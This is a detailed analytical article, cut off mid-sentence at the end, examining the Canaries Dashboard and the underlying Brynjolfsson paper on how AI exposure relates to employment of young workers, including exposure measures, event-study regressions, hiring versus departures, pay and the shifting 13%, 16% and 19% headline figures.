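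The old ratings are a better guide to where people use AI than one might expect. In a 2026 study of labor market impacts, Anthropic found that tasks with a score of 0.5 or 1 accounted for 97% of observed Claude use. This suggests that raters missed few of the tasks people now bring to a chatbot, though it is little evidence about robots or software that works without a chat window. The scores' age is also an advantage for research, because nobody in 2023 could have adjusted them to fit the employment figures of 2026. If the lab updates the scores, it would help to keep the original series running too.

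### Exposure, use and demand

Raters did much worse at predicting how much people would use AI, which they weren't asked to do. By the Eloundou scores, 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations is exposed to AI. Anthropic calculated a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work, and gives augmentation half the weight of automation. By that measure, 33% of the work in those occupations was covered. One task that the raters considered fully exposed, authorizing drug refills, didn't appear in the Claude data. Laws, old software and the need for a person to check the result can all keep people from using AI for tasks it could do.

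An average can also hide how exposure is spread across the tasks in a job. An occupation in which every task is E2 scores 0.5, and so does one in which half the tasks are E1 and half are E0, so the dashboard treats them the same. In the second occupation, people may spend more time on the tasks AI can't do. Anthropic cites research by Hampole and co-authors, who argue that higher average exposure reduces the demand for labor, but that concentration of exposure in a few tasks can offset this.

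Employment in an exposed occupation also depends on demand. Suppose AI cuts the labor needed for each website by 20%, and the price also falls by 20%. If customers then order 10% more websites, the total work needed is 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88 of what it was, and employment falls by 12%. If they order 30% more, it is 1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04, and employment grows by 4%. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues did not intend the score to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them more productive, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges in its research note that its measures don't account for how demand responds to lower prices.

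This is a serious limitation for anyone who reads exposure as a forecast of job losses. It matters less for the dashboard's basic purpose, which is to show whether employment in exposed and less exposed occupations diverges. But if some exposed occupations grow because of AI while others shrink, an average across the quintile will hide both changes.

### How far the measures agree

Different measures produce broadly similar rankings, with computer and office work high and manual work low. Anthropic's observed exposure measure ranks computer programmers first, with 75% coverage, followed by customer service representatives. It gives zero coverage to 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

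Two respectable measures of exposure can still give different results. When Anthropic compared exposure with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The Eloundou scores alone showed no such relationship. Because these are projections rather than outcomes, the difference doesn't prove that observed exposure is the better measure.

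The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures share sources. Anthropic's builds on the Eloundou scores, and both use O*NET's task descriptions. If O*NET describes a job badly, the error carries into every measure that uses it. Older indexes built in other ways agree less closely. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with six earlier indexes, taking wages into account, between 28% and 40% of the variation remained unexplained. Their scores were mostly unrelated to one well-known index, which links AI to human abilities instead of tasks.

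### What OpenAI's framework would change

The lab plans to explore other measures, including one from OpenAI that tries to account for demand. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) considers not only exposure but also whether the job needs a human for legal, relational or physical reasons, and how much more people would buy if the price fell (the elasticity of demand). Richmond then sorts more than 900 occupations into four groups and compares them with work-related use of ChatGPT by consumers in the second half of 2025.

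| Group | Share of US jobs | Work AI could affect | Work with observed ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

A job is high-risk if it is highly exposed to AI, has little need for a human, and would not gain enough extra demand to make up for the labor saved. Jobs that will reorganize still need people, but perhaps fewer of them. Court reporters, for example, are near the top of GPT-4's exposure ranking, but in most jurisdictions the law requires a human to certify each transcript.

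The main change to the dashboard would be to split up the most exposed quintile, which now groups jobs with very different prospects. The exposure ratings would stay the same, because Richmond takes them from Eloundou and colleagues. The new inputs are also less reliable than they look. The elasticities come from asking a GPT model how demand would respond to a 10% price cut over two to three years. Richmond calls the results largely consistent with published research, but the estimates for teachers, between −0.3 and −0.45, are about half the size of the −0.72 that one study found in Wisconsin.

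Richmond presents the ChatGPT data as validation because use is much higher in the high-risk group than in the group with less immediate change. But use is almost as high in jobs that should grow (22.7%) as in the high-risk group (23.8%). The usage data therefore support the lab's existing distinction between more and less exposed work, but not the new distinction between jobs that will shrink and jobs that will grow. Unemployment data don't yet support the new distinction either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three more exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change.

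A framework that gives each occupation a single label, regardless of age, can't explain what has happened to software developers. Richmond estimates that demand for their output is among the most elastic of any occupation, which suggests employment should grow. But in the Canaries sample, employment has fallen among the youngest developers while rising among older ones.

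## What the Canaries Dashboard shows about entry-level employment

The split between younger and older software developers appears, in weaker form, across much of the Canaries Dashboard. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in AI-exposed occupations has shrunk for workers aged 22 to 25, while for workers of all ages together it has grown only a little more slowly than employment in other occupations.

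Most of the charts plot the employment index, with November 2022 as the base month. Each line follows an age group rather than a fixed set of people, so most workers who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 now count in the next group's line. The youngest group's line can therefore fall without anyone losing a job, if firms hire too few young people to replace those who turn 26.

### The last twelve months

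The page opens with changes in employment over the latest twelve months. Lichtenberg reports that at launch, with data through April 2026, employment across all ages was down 0.2% from a year earlier in the most exposed occupations and up 0.1% in the least exposed. ADP Research has since published figures for later months, and the June and July columns below come from Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* posts on those months' data.

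| Age | Exposure | Year to June 2026 | Year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Most exposed | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages | Least exposed | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| 22–25 | Most exposed | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| 22–25 | Least exposed | 0% | 0% |
| 26–30 | Most exposed | −2.6% | −2.1% |
| 26–30 | Least exposed | +0.9% | +1.8% |

Richardson calls July the 34th straight month of contraction for the youngest workers in highly exposed jobs, a run that began in October 2023. The posts give only twelve-month changes, so this presumably means that employment was lower in each month than a year earlier, not that it fell every month. Lichtenberg puts the average monthly change at about −0.3%, and Brynjolfsson describes the monthly changes as noisy.

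Comparing the same month in two years removes seasonal swings, such as the summer intake of graduates, but the result depends on both months. The year-over-year decline eased from 4.3% in June to 3.0% in July. That could reflect stronger employment in July 2026 or weaker employment in July 2025, so it is too early to call it a recovery.

In the year to July, the most exposed workers aged 26 to 30 trailed the least exposed by 3.9 percentage points, a wider gap than the 3.0 points among those aged 22 to 25. One possible reason is that firms hired fewer 23-year-olds in 2023 and 2024, which would leave them with fewer 26-year-olds now unless they made up for it by hiring people later. One month's figures can't establish this, but the older group deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the public debate treats the problem as one for people in their first jobs.

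### All ages since November 2022

The first line chart has one line for each exposure quintile, with all ages combined. For this chart and the next, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports average annual growth since November 2022 rather than the twelve-month change. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by an average of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Employment grew in all five groups, but most slowly in the two most exposed.

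The two measures can have opposite signs. In the most exposed occupations, employment rose by 1.1% a year on average over the whole period but fell by 0.2% in its final year. Press coverage has sometimes made it sound as if growth had sped up, when it had stalled. Richardson wrote in her launch column that annual employment growth in exposed occupations "has increased by 1.1 percent", and Lichtenberg's article has nearly the same wording.

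### From growth rates to levels

The second line chart lets the reader choose an age group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations shrank by 3.8% a year up to April 2026, while employment in the least exposed grew by 2.0% a year.

A yearly rate makes the change look smaller than it is, because it compounds. November 2022 to April 2026 is 41 months, or 3.42 years, so the index in April 2026 is

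(1 + growth per year)^3.42.

| Group | Growth per year | Calculation | Index, April 2026 | Change since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, most exposed | +1.1% | 1.011^3.42 | 1.04 | +4% |
| All ages, least exposed | +2.0% | 1.020^3.42 | 1.07 | +7% |
| Ages 22–25, most exposed | −3.8% | 0.962^3.42 | 0.88 | −12% |
| Ages 22–25, least exposed | +2.0% | 1.020^3.42 | 1.07 | +7% |

Young workers did worse than everyone else only in occupations exposed to AI. In the least exposed occupations, they did just as well, so the chart doesn't fit well with a general slump in youth hiring.

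The last two rows are about 19 percentage points apart, in line with the 19% slower growth in Chandar's slides for the same months. The relative shortfall is 1 − 0.876/1.070, or about 18%. The lab's better-known figure of 19% uses data through June and compares the top two quintiles with the bottom three, so its closeness to these results is partly a coincidence.

The gap has been widening more slowly recently. From November 2022 to April 2026 it grew by an average of 5.8 points a year (3.8 plus 2.0). It grew by 4.3 points in the year to June 2026 and by 3.0 in the year to July. The slowdown up to June happened because young workers' employment in the least exposed occupations stopped growing. In the exposed jobs, Lichtenberg reports that the early-career decline steepened from 2.8% a year up to April 2024 to more than 4% a year since. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that the past year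 was poor for young workers in both groups.

### How the pattern fades with age

On the same chart, the five lines are closer together for older age groups. The lab sees faint signs of the pattern up to age 34 and none beyond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quantified this with data through June 2026, using firms in the records since 2021 and no controls. The table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed quintile was above or below growth in the least exposed.

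| Age | Difference in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −19 |
| 26–30 | −7 |
| 31–34 | −3 |
| 35–40 | −3 |
| 41–49 | +2 |
| 50 and over | −2 |

Only the first two are clearly different from zero. The drop from 19 points to 7 is large for groups only a few years apart, which suggests that whatever is happening mostly affects entry into these jobs.

The next chart combines all occupations and has one line per age group. In the paper's version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% among 35- to 40-year-olds. The 2% decline among the youngest workers is the net result of a fall of about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and a rise of about 10% in the other three.

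The sample's composition in November 2022, shown in another chart, helps explain why the all-ages lines stay so close together. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so an 11% fall in those quintiles reduces the age group's employment by about 6%. That is less than half a percent of the whole sample, so a decline of this size could go on for years without showing up in a national employment total.

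### Four occupations

The dashboard then shows four occupations, each with a line for every age group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes them as follows.

Employment among software developers has fallen a lot at ages 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown at older ages. Customer service representatives, the other highly exposed occupation, show a similar pattern, with declines up to age 30 and growth after that.

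The other two occupations are much less exposed to AI. Among stock clerks, employment trends vary little with age. Among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers, the reverse of the pattern among developers.

Customer service is the more informative of the two examples of AI-exposed occupations. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which might explain why they have fewer junior developers, but it less obviously explains why banks and airlines have fewer junior call center staff.

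Still, the lab chose these occupations to illustrate a pattern it had already found, so they can't confirm it. A count of all the occupations is a better guide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment had risen since 2022 in about 60% of the occupations in the least exposed quintile and about 30% of those in the most exposed. Growth was less common in the most exposed occupations, but it occurred in enough of them that a student choosing a career couldn't judge the outlook for a particular job from its quintile.

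### Automation and augmentation

The next charts group occupations by their automation and augmentation ratios. Early-career employment has fallen or grown less in occupations where a higher share of AI use is automation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds "no clear monotonic relationship" with the augmentation ratio, meaning that early-career employment doesn't steadily rise or fall as that ratio increases.

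Richardson read the launch charts more optimistically, writing that occupations "primed for AI augmentation" have had more enduring employment growth than those where people use AI to automate. The charts support the warning about automation better than they support this optimism about augmentation, because employment for young workers doesn't rise consistently with the augmentation ratio.

Sorting occupations by automation also partly sorts them by how much people use Claude at all, which readers can't see in the automation chart. In the March 2025 edition of Anthropic's data, the average occupation in the lowest automation group accounted for 0.05% of conversations with Claude, compared with 0.73% for the average occupation in the highest group.

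Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to separate automation from augmentation with a regression that includes both, along with total use. They measure each in standard deviations, which describe the typical spread between occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point from age 41 on. Neither augmentation nor total use had a statistically significant link to the youngest workers' employment. Among workers over 40, more augmentation went with growth about 2 points higher. These results give Richardson's reading some support for experienced workers, but not for entry-level workers.

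The result for automation also holds with data from three later editions of Anthropic's index, where the estimate for the youngest workers is about 8 points instead of 10. Those editions include business use through the API, so the finding doesn't depend on what people do on the Claude website. However, the regression doesn't control for other differences between occupations. Jobs that people can hand over to AI may also be jobs that employers can easily send abroad or stop filling in a weak market.

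Between July and October, the term in the dashboard's headings changed from "augmentation" to "complementarity". The measure is still called the augmentation ratio, and the underlying classification of conversations is the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also switched to "complementarity" in their August paper, to avoid confusion with "labor-augmenting technology", which in economic growth theory means technology that multiplies the effective amount of labor.

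### Women and men

The last group of charts compares women and men, using workers whose gender is on record. Young women's employment has grown more slowly than young men's. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that this is both because women hold more exposed jobs and because they do worse than men in jobs with the same exposure.

| Ages 22 to 25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most exposed quintile | 43.8% | 32.4% |
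| Share in the second most exposed quintile | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Growth per year since November 2022, most exposed | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Growth per year since November 2022, least exposed | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Last twelve months, most exposed | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Last twelve months, least exposed | −3.6% | +1.1% |

Since November 2022, employment growth has been lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed by a similar amount for women (5.8 points a year) and men (5.2 points). The lab concludes that the gender differences related to AI come mainly from which jobs women hold, rather than from a larger effect on women within the most exposed jobs.

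That conclusion is fair, but a rough calculation suggests that job mix accounts for only about a third of the difference between young women's and young men's employment growth. The 11% fall in the two most exposed quintiles and the 10% rise in the other three work out to −3.2% and +2.7% a year, a difference of 5.9 points. The share of women who work in the two most exposed quintiles is 14.5 points higher than the share of men (65.0% against 50.5%), which would lower women's overall growth by about 0.145 × 5.9, or 0.9 points a year. Within the quintiles in the table, women's growth trails men's by between 1.4 and 2.0 points a year. Most of the difference that job mix doesn't explain is a gap that also exists in the jobs AI affects least.

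Since 2022, the gap between women and men has been slightly larger in the more exposed groups, as the lab says, at 2.0 points in the most exposed quintile and 1.4 in the least exposed. But over the last twelve months, the gap was larger in the least exposed quintile, at 4.7 points compared with 2.3 in the most exposed.

The 4.7 points may not mean much, because the group is small enough that a few large employers could move the figure. If the 340,000 or so early-career workers in the sample were spread across the quintiles like everyone else, about 22,000 of them would be in the least exposed quintile. Women are probably a minority of those, since the quintile includes construction helpers and mechanics.

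### Which figures belong to which release

The dates on the dashboard and its documents can make figures look newer than they are.

| Release | Data through | Figures for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2026 | April 2026 | −3.8% a year in the most exposed jobs and +2.0% in the least, since November 2022 |
| July 22, 2026 | June 2026 | −4.3% and 0% over twelve months; the comparison of women and men |
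| August 2026 | July 2026 | −3.0% and 0% over twelve months |
| October 21, 2026 | Probably September 2026 | Updated charts, with no new figures in the text |

The newest release is dated October 21. The page doesn't list the last month of data, but it is probably September, given the usual delay of about three weeks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab scheduled the next release for November 18, but its page still had the October date on December 5.

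The text around the charts is older than the charts. The figures for women and men in the October version are identical to those of July 22, so they run through June at the latest. The captions for the age groups and the four occupations haven't changed since July either. The October page's statement that the declines in exposed occupations are deepening repeats a sentence from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June research note, so it isn't evidence about September, though it may still be true. Richardson's figures for July are more recent than any number in the dashboard's text.

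The research note has the same problem because the lab revised it on August 10 but kept the April employment figures. Citing those figures as August data would misdate them by four months.

### What the lines leave out

The charts show raw trends, not adjusted for interest rates, education, remote work or anything else that differs between exposed and less exposed jobs, and the lab presents them as correlations. They also don't show whether a group shrank because firms hired fewer people or because more people left. Since the charts cover a fixed set of established ADP clients, a decline on the dashboard doesn't necessarily mean that employment fell by the same amount nationally.

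The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes on the dashboard that the February 2026 update of the paper, with its broadest set of controls, finds statistically significant declines in exposed occupations only from 2024, and that other factors probably drove the earlier declines. On the charts, though, the early-career lines begin to separate well before 2024. The captions measure from November 2022, so their figures include losses that the lab doesn't attribute to AI.

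The choice of base month adds to this impression. The index sets every group to 1 in November 2022, so the lines always meet in the month ChatGPT was released, whatever they were doing before. Readers need earlier data to judge whether the lines were already moving apart, and the dashboard shows less of it with each release. The launch charts began in May 2021, 18 months before the base month. If the October charts run through September, they begin in October 2021, only 13 months before it. The paper's second sample of firms goes back to January 2018, so it is much better suited to checking for earlier trends.

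## The study behind the dashboard and its changing headline figure

The Canaries Dashboard updates charts from one paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. It leaves out some of the paper's work, including regressions, separate measures of hiring and departures, and data on pay. The paper's three main versions put the gap in young workers' employment at 13%, 16% and 19%. The authors calculated the last figure differently from the first two, so the rise to 19% does not by itself show that the effect grew.

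The paper compares employment trends in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, separately for six age groups. Older workers serve as a check, because if demand for an occupation's work had fallen sharply, employers would probably need fewer people of every age. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that in the two most exposed quintiles, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026, while that of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11%. But anything that mainly hurts newcomers, such as a general hiring freeze, would also spare older workers, so the check isn't perfect.

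### Comparing jobs within the same firm

A simple comparison of occupations can mislead if exposed young workers are concentrated in firms with other problems. Suppose rising interest rates hurt technology companies more than hospitals. Technology companies employ many young programmers, so young people's employment in exposed jobs would fall even if AI had no effect. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use an event study, a regression that estimates the gap between groups in each month before and after an event. The November 2025 version gives it as

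log(E[y_{f,q,t}]) = Σ_{q′≠1} Σ_{j≠−1} γ_{q′,j} 1{t = j} 1{q′ = q} + α_{f,q} + β_{f,t} + ε_{f,q,t}

The authors estimate this separately for each age group. For workers aged 22 to 25, the terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f, q, t | The firm, the exposure quintile and the month. Months count from the release of ChatGPT, so t = −1 is October 2022. |
| y_{f,q,t} | The number of 22- to 25-year-olds that firm f employs in quintile q in month t |
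| E[…] | The expected value, or average once chance variation cancels out |
| q′, j | Labels for the quintiles and months in the two sums, which leave out quintile 1 and October 2022 |
| 1{…} | An indicator that equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false |
| γ_{q′,j} | The gap between quintile q′ and quintile 1 in month j, compared with the same gap in October 2022 |
| α_{f,q} | The firm-quintile effect, which allows for each firm's usual mix of jobs |
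| β_{f,t} | The firm-month effect, which captures anything that changes employment at firm f in month t by the same proportion in every quintile |
| ε_{f,q,t} | The error term, for whatever the other terms don't explain |

For workers in quintile 5 in September 2025, the indicators reduce the double sum to a single γ, the one for that quintile and month. The August 2026 revision uses the same equation but makes November 2022 the reference month.

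A hypothetical firm illustrates the firm-month effect. In October 2022 it employs 50 young warehouse workers, whose jobs have little exposure to AI, and 50 young customer service representatives, whose jobs are highly exposed. By September 2025 it employs 40 young warehouse workers and 36 young representatives. A lost contract or higher borrowing costs might explain why the firm shrank, but a shock to the whole firm should reduce both groups by about the same proportion. The firm-month effect therefore absorbs a 20% fall in both groups. The representatives are at 72% of their original number and the warehouse workers at 80%, which leaves a relative decline of 10% among the representatives (0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.90). If both groups had fallen to 36, the firm would have added nothing to the estimated gap.

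The authors use a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, because some firms have no young workers in a particular quintile in some months, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. They include only firms with at least ten workers in the age group every month and an average of about two in each quintile. A software company with no young manual workers would be excluded, even though it employs the kind of people the paper is about.

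Firm-month effects can also remove part of AI's effect. Suppose a translation agency loses customers to chatbots and cuts all its staff by the same proportion. The regression would treat this as a shock to the firm, although AI caused it. But these effects can't remove a shock to only one kind of job within a firm, such as programmer job cuts after the firm hired too many during the pandemic.

In the November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 15 log points relative to the least exposed quintile. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is close to 1% for small changes. The estimates for older groups were generally much smaller and not statistically significant.

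### The six facts in the August 2026 revision

The full title promises "six facts", and every version has had six, but they have changed. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the following:

1. AI has not caused widespread job losses that are visible in the payroll data. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile.
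2. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. This gap has widened since the first version of the paper.
4. The gap comes mainly from less hiring, not from more departures.
5. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.
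6. The adjustment has come through employment rather than base pay.

In the November 2025 version, the first fact was the decline among young workers, the fourth was the result of the within-firm regression, and the sixth was that the findings held up under other ways of constructing the sample. In the revision, the first fact is the absence of widespread job losses and the fourth is about hiring. The within-firm regression is still in the paper but is no longer one of the six facts. The new list is more cautious and gives more information about how the gap arose.

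The revision also breaks the results down by region. Early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. But the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 26 percentage points in both the West and the Northeast, because employment in the least exposed quintile grew more in the Northeast. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large fall in employment.

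### Less hiring, not more departures

Employment in a group can shrink because more people leave, which is the bigger worry for a 23-year-old with a job, or because fewer people join, which is the bigger worry for a student about to graduate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation when a worker on the payroll one month is absent the next. They total each over twelve months and divide by the group's headcount at the start of that period. The separation rate combines layoffs and resignations.

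Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen for all ages and levels of AI exposure, a pattern economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. If firms had been pushing out young staff to replace them with AI, the rate in exposed jobs should have risen, or at least fallen less. However, a gap in hiring rates between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022.

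A group of workers can shrink even when fewer of them leave their firms, if hiring falls by more than departures do. Suppose a group of 1,000 young workers normally gains 430 new hires a year, loses 350 people who leave their firms, and loses a net 80 because more workers turn 26 than turn 22. Its size stays the same. If departures then drop to 330 and hires to 380, the group ends the year with 1,000 + 380 − 330 − 80 = 970 workers, a 3% decline.

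Young workers can also leave a group while staying at their firm, by getting older or moving to an occupation in another exposure quintile. The authors measured both and found that neither had changed enough to explain the gap.

A harder problem is that young people in exposed jobs depend more on current hiring than other workers do. Many of these jobs require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, while workers in less exposed jobs often start earlier. A hiring slowdown unrelated to AI could therefore affect the exposed group more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pattern also appears in occupations with few graduates and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the difference in starting age matters less. This is reasonable, but their sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its employment figures are volatile.

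Some of the drop in hiring would have happened anyway, because firms have fewer positions to fill when fewer people resign. Fewer resignations can't explain the decline in headcount, however, because a firm that replaced everyone who left would stay the same size.

Given this result, layoff announcements and unemployment claims could miss most of any harm from AI, since the people affected may never have had the job. They may be in graduate school, in a less exposed occupation, at a firm outside the sample or out of work, and the payroll records can't show which.

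### Why base pay has hardly moved

The authors find little difference in inflation-adjusted base pay trends between more and less exposed occupations at any age, even though one would expect pay in exposed jobs to fall or grow more slowly if employers want fewer young workers in them.

When a firm stops hiring beginners, the average pay of its young staff rises even if nobody gets a raise, because those who remain have more experience and higher salaries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore look separately at people who stayed at the same firm and people who had just joined one. Among those who stayed, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, for young and older workers alike. Starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure among young new hires, and rose slightly faster in exposed jobs among older ones. All these differences are much smaller than the gap in employment.

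One explanation is that wages are slow to adjust. Employers rarely cut salaries, and they may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to offer the next recruit less than the last one. The other explanation draws on work by the economists Autor and Thompson. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the rest requires more expertise, so employment may fall while pay rises. If AI takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Both could be happening at once, with their effects on pay canceling out in the averages.

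Pay could also be changing in ways the data don't show, because base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid, highly exposed jobs. The paper gives good evidence that salaries have barely responded, but it doesn't show whether total earnings have.

### Three headline figures from two methods

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) released the first version of the paper in August 2025 with a headline decline of 13%. The November 2025 version raised this to 16%, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues still used when they presented the paper at a conference in January 2026. Both figures came from the within-firm regression, which compares the most exposed quintile with the least exposed. The 19% in the August 2026 revision comes from a descriptive comparison of headcounts between the two most exposed quintiles and the other three, with no controls for the firm or anything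 else.

The revision gives enough detail to follow each method separately:

| Version | Data through | Headline | Within-firm estimate, log points | Descriptive shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | −11.7 | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | −15 | Not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | −5.3 | 19% |

The within-firm estimates in the table all use the same rules for including firms. The descriptive shortfall grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, less than the 6 points the headlines suggest. It had taken 32 months to reach 15%, so the gap has kept widening but shows no sign of speeding up.

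By contrast, the within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank to 5.3 log points, less than half its original size, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed quintile went from −10.5 to −12.8. The authors say the within-firm estimates are the results most sensitive to their new ways of matching occupations and filling in missing codes. If they had kept the old method for the headline figure, it would have dropped to about 5%.

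The two earlier headlines also seem slightly too high for the estimates behind them. A fall of 15 log points is a decline of

1 − e^(−0.15) = 0.139, or about 14%.

The published 16% matches e^(0.15) − 1 = 0.162, which is how far the least exposed group is above the most exposed group, rather than how far the most exposed group is below the least exposed. Similarly, a decline of 11.7 log points is 11%, not 13%. The differences are small, but they are another reason not to put the three headline figures on one chart.

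Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize the descriptive figure because it "requires no modeling choices". That is a good reason to prefer it, and outsiders can check the calculation. But the authors still had to choose a base month, a way to group the quintiles and a way to fill in missing codes. The grouping makes little difference, since comparing only the most and least exposed quintiles gives about 18%. Dropping the firm controls matters more, because the new figure includes the effects of firms' other troubles, which the controls were meant to remove.

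### What the 19% figure means

In a footnote to their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the two numbers behind the figure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. The relative shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, or 19%.

The 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 young workers, using the paper's finding that about 57% of the age group worked in the two most exposed quintiles.

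| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 570 | 507 | −63 |
| Other three quintiles | 430 | 473 | +43 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |

To keep pace with the less exposed occupations, employment in the exposed ones would have had to grow from 570 to 627. Instead it fell by 63 to 507, leaving it 120, or 19%, short of 627. Nearly half of that shortfall is growth the exposed occupations missed out on, and the rest is jobs they lost. Young workers' total employment fell by only 20.

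The comparison would also exaggerate the damage if some young people who couldn't find exposed jobs took less exposed ones instead. Each of them would widen the gap twice, by lowering employment in exposed occupations and raising it in less exposed ones. A graduate who becomes a warehouse worker instead of an analyst may well be worse off, but she still has a job. The authors note that growth in less exposed occupations did not fully make up for the decline in exposed ones, which fits the net loss of 20 in the table. It is unknown how much of that growth came from people who changed their plans.

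Nor does the calculation establish a cause. It would give the same 19% if AI explained the whole gap, part of it or none.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

The paper's main suggestion is that AI, if it is responsible, affects a 23-year-old programmer more than a 45-year-old one because they know different things. Codified knowledge is formal and written down, so people can learn it from courses, textbooks and manuals. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A new accountant knows the rules for recording a lease, while an experienced one may also sense which client's figures need a second look.

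Language models learn largely from text, so they should be better at supplying codified knowledge. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that young workers offer relatively more of this knowledge, and that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring them. Experienced workers may become more productive because AI can do work they once gave to juniors. Firms also have little incentive to train beginners who might soon leave for a competitor, and they have even less reason to hire them if their work is worth less in the meantime.

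When the paper first came out, Fortune (2025) reported that experience and tacit knowledge were becoming crucial in protecting workers from displacement. But the November version still described this explanation only as a possibility, and the authors did not publish a test of it until August 2026.

For that test, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini model to rate 7,514 job titles from ADP's records. They gave the model a description of each job and had it score the job's reliance on codified knowledge from 1 to 10, then did the same for tacit knowledge in a separate request. A job could score high on both. The instructions included examples from the O*NET database, such as mathematics, law and programming for codified knowledge, and negotiation, mechanical work and coaching for tacit knowledge.

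Brynjolfsson and colleagues then averaged the scores of all the job titles in each occupation. They labeled an occupation high or low on each scale depending on whether its score was above or below the average for all workers in November 2022. This produced four groups, from high on both scales to low on both.

As the theory predicts, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment among older workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

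The finding for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the authors account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, because jobs that rely on book learning are mostly jobs for graduates. The data therefore don't show whether the cause is AI replacing codified knowledge or a weak market for graduates in general. The finding for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment, but it doesn't explain why young people are getting fewer jobs.

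The scoring method also has problems. The authors instructed the model to treat programming as codified, so software developers were likely to score high whatever their work involves in practice. They also listed medicine as codified, although much of a doctor's skill comes from seeing patients. In the main text, they add some confusion by describing the scores as based on required education, work experience and training. The appendix is more reliable on the method because it contains the model's full instructions.

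The authors suggest that experience may offer less protection in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In these occupations, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends up to age 30, and in the November version it extended up to 40. Weaker protection would make sense for a job that people can master in a few months, where a worker with ten years' experience may know little that a newcomer couldn't soon learn.

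## Whether AI caused the gap among young workers

When ChatGPT came out, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been raising interest rates since March 2022, technology firms were cutting back after a pandemic hiring spree, and many office employees still worked from home. Any of these could have reduced entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations with one regression. They calculate the percentage change in each occupation's employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026, then estimate how much lower that change was in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. They then add a control, such as each occupation's share of college graduates, to compare occupations that are similar in that respect. If the gap shrinks, part of what looked like an effect of AI may come from whatever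 the control measures.

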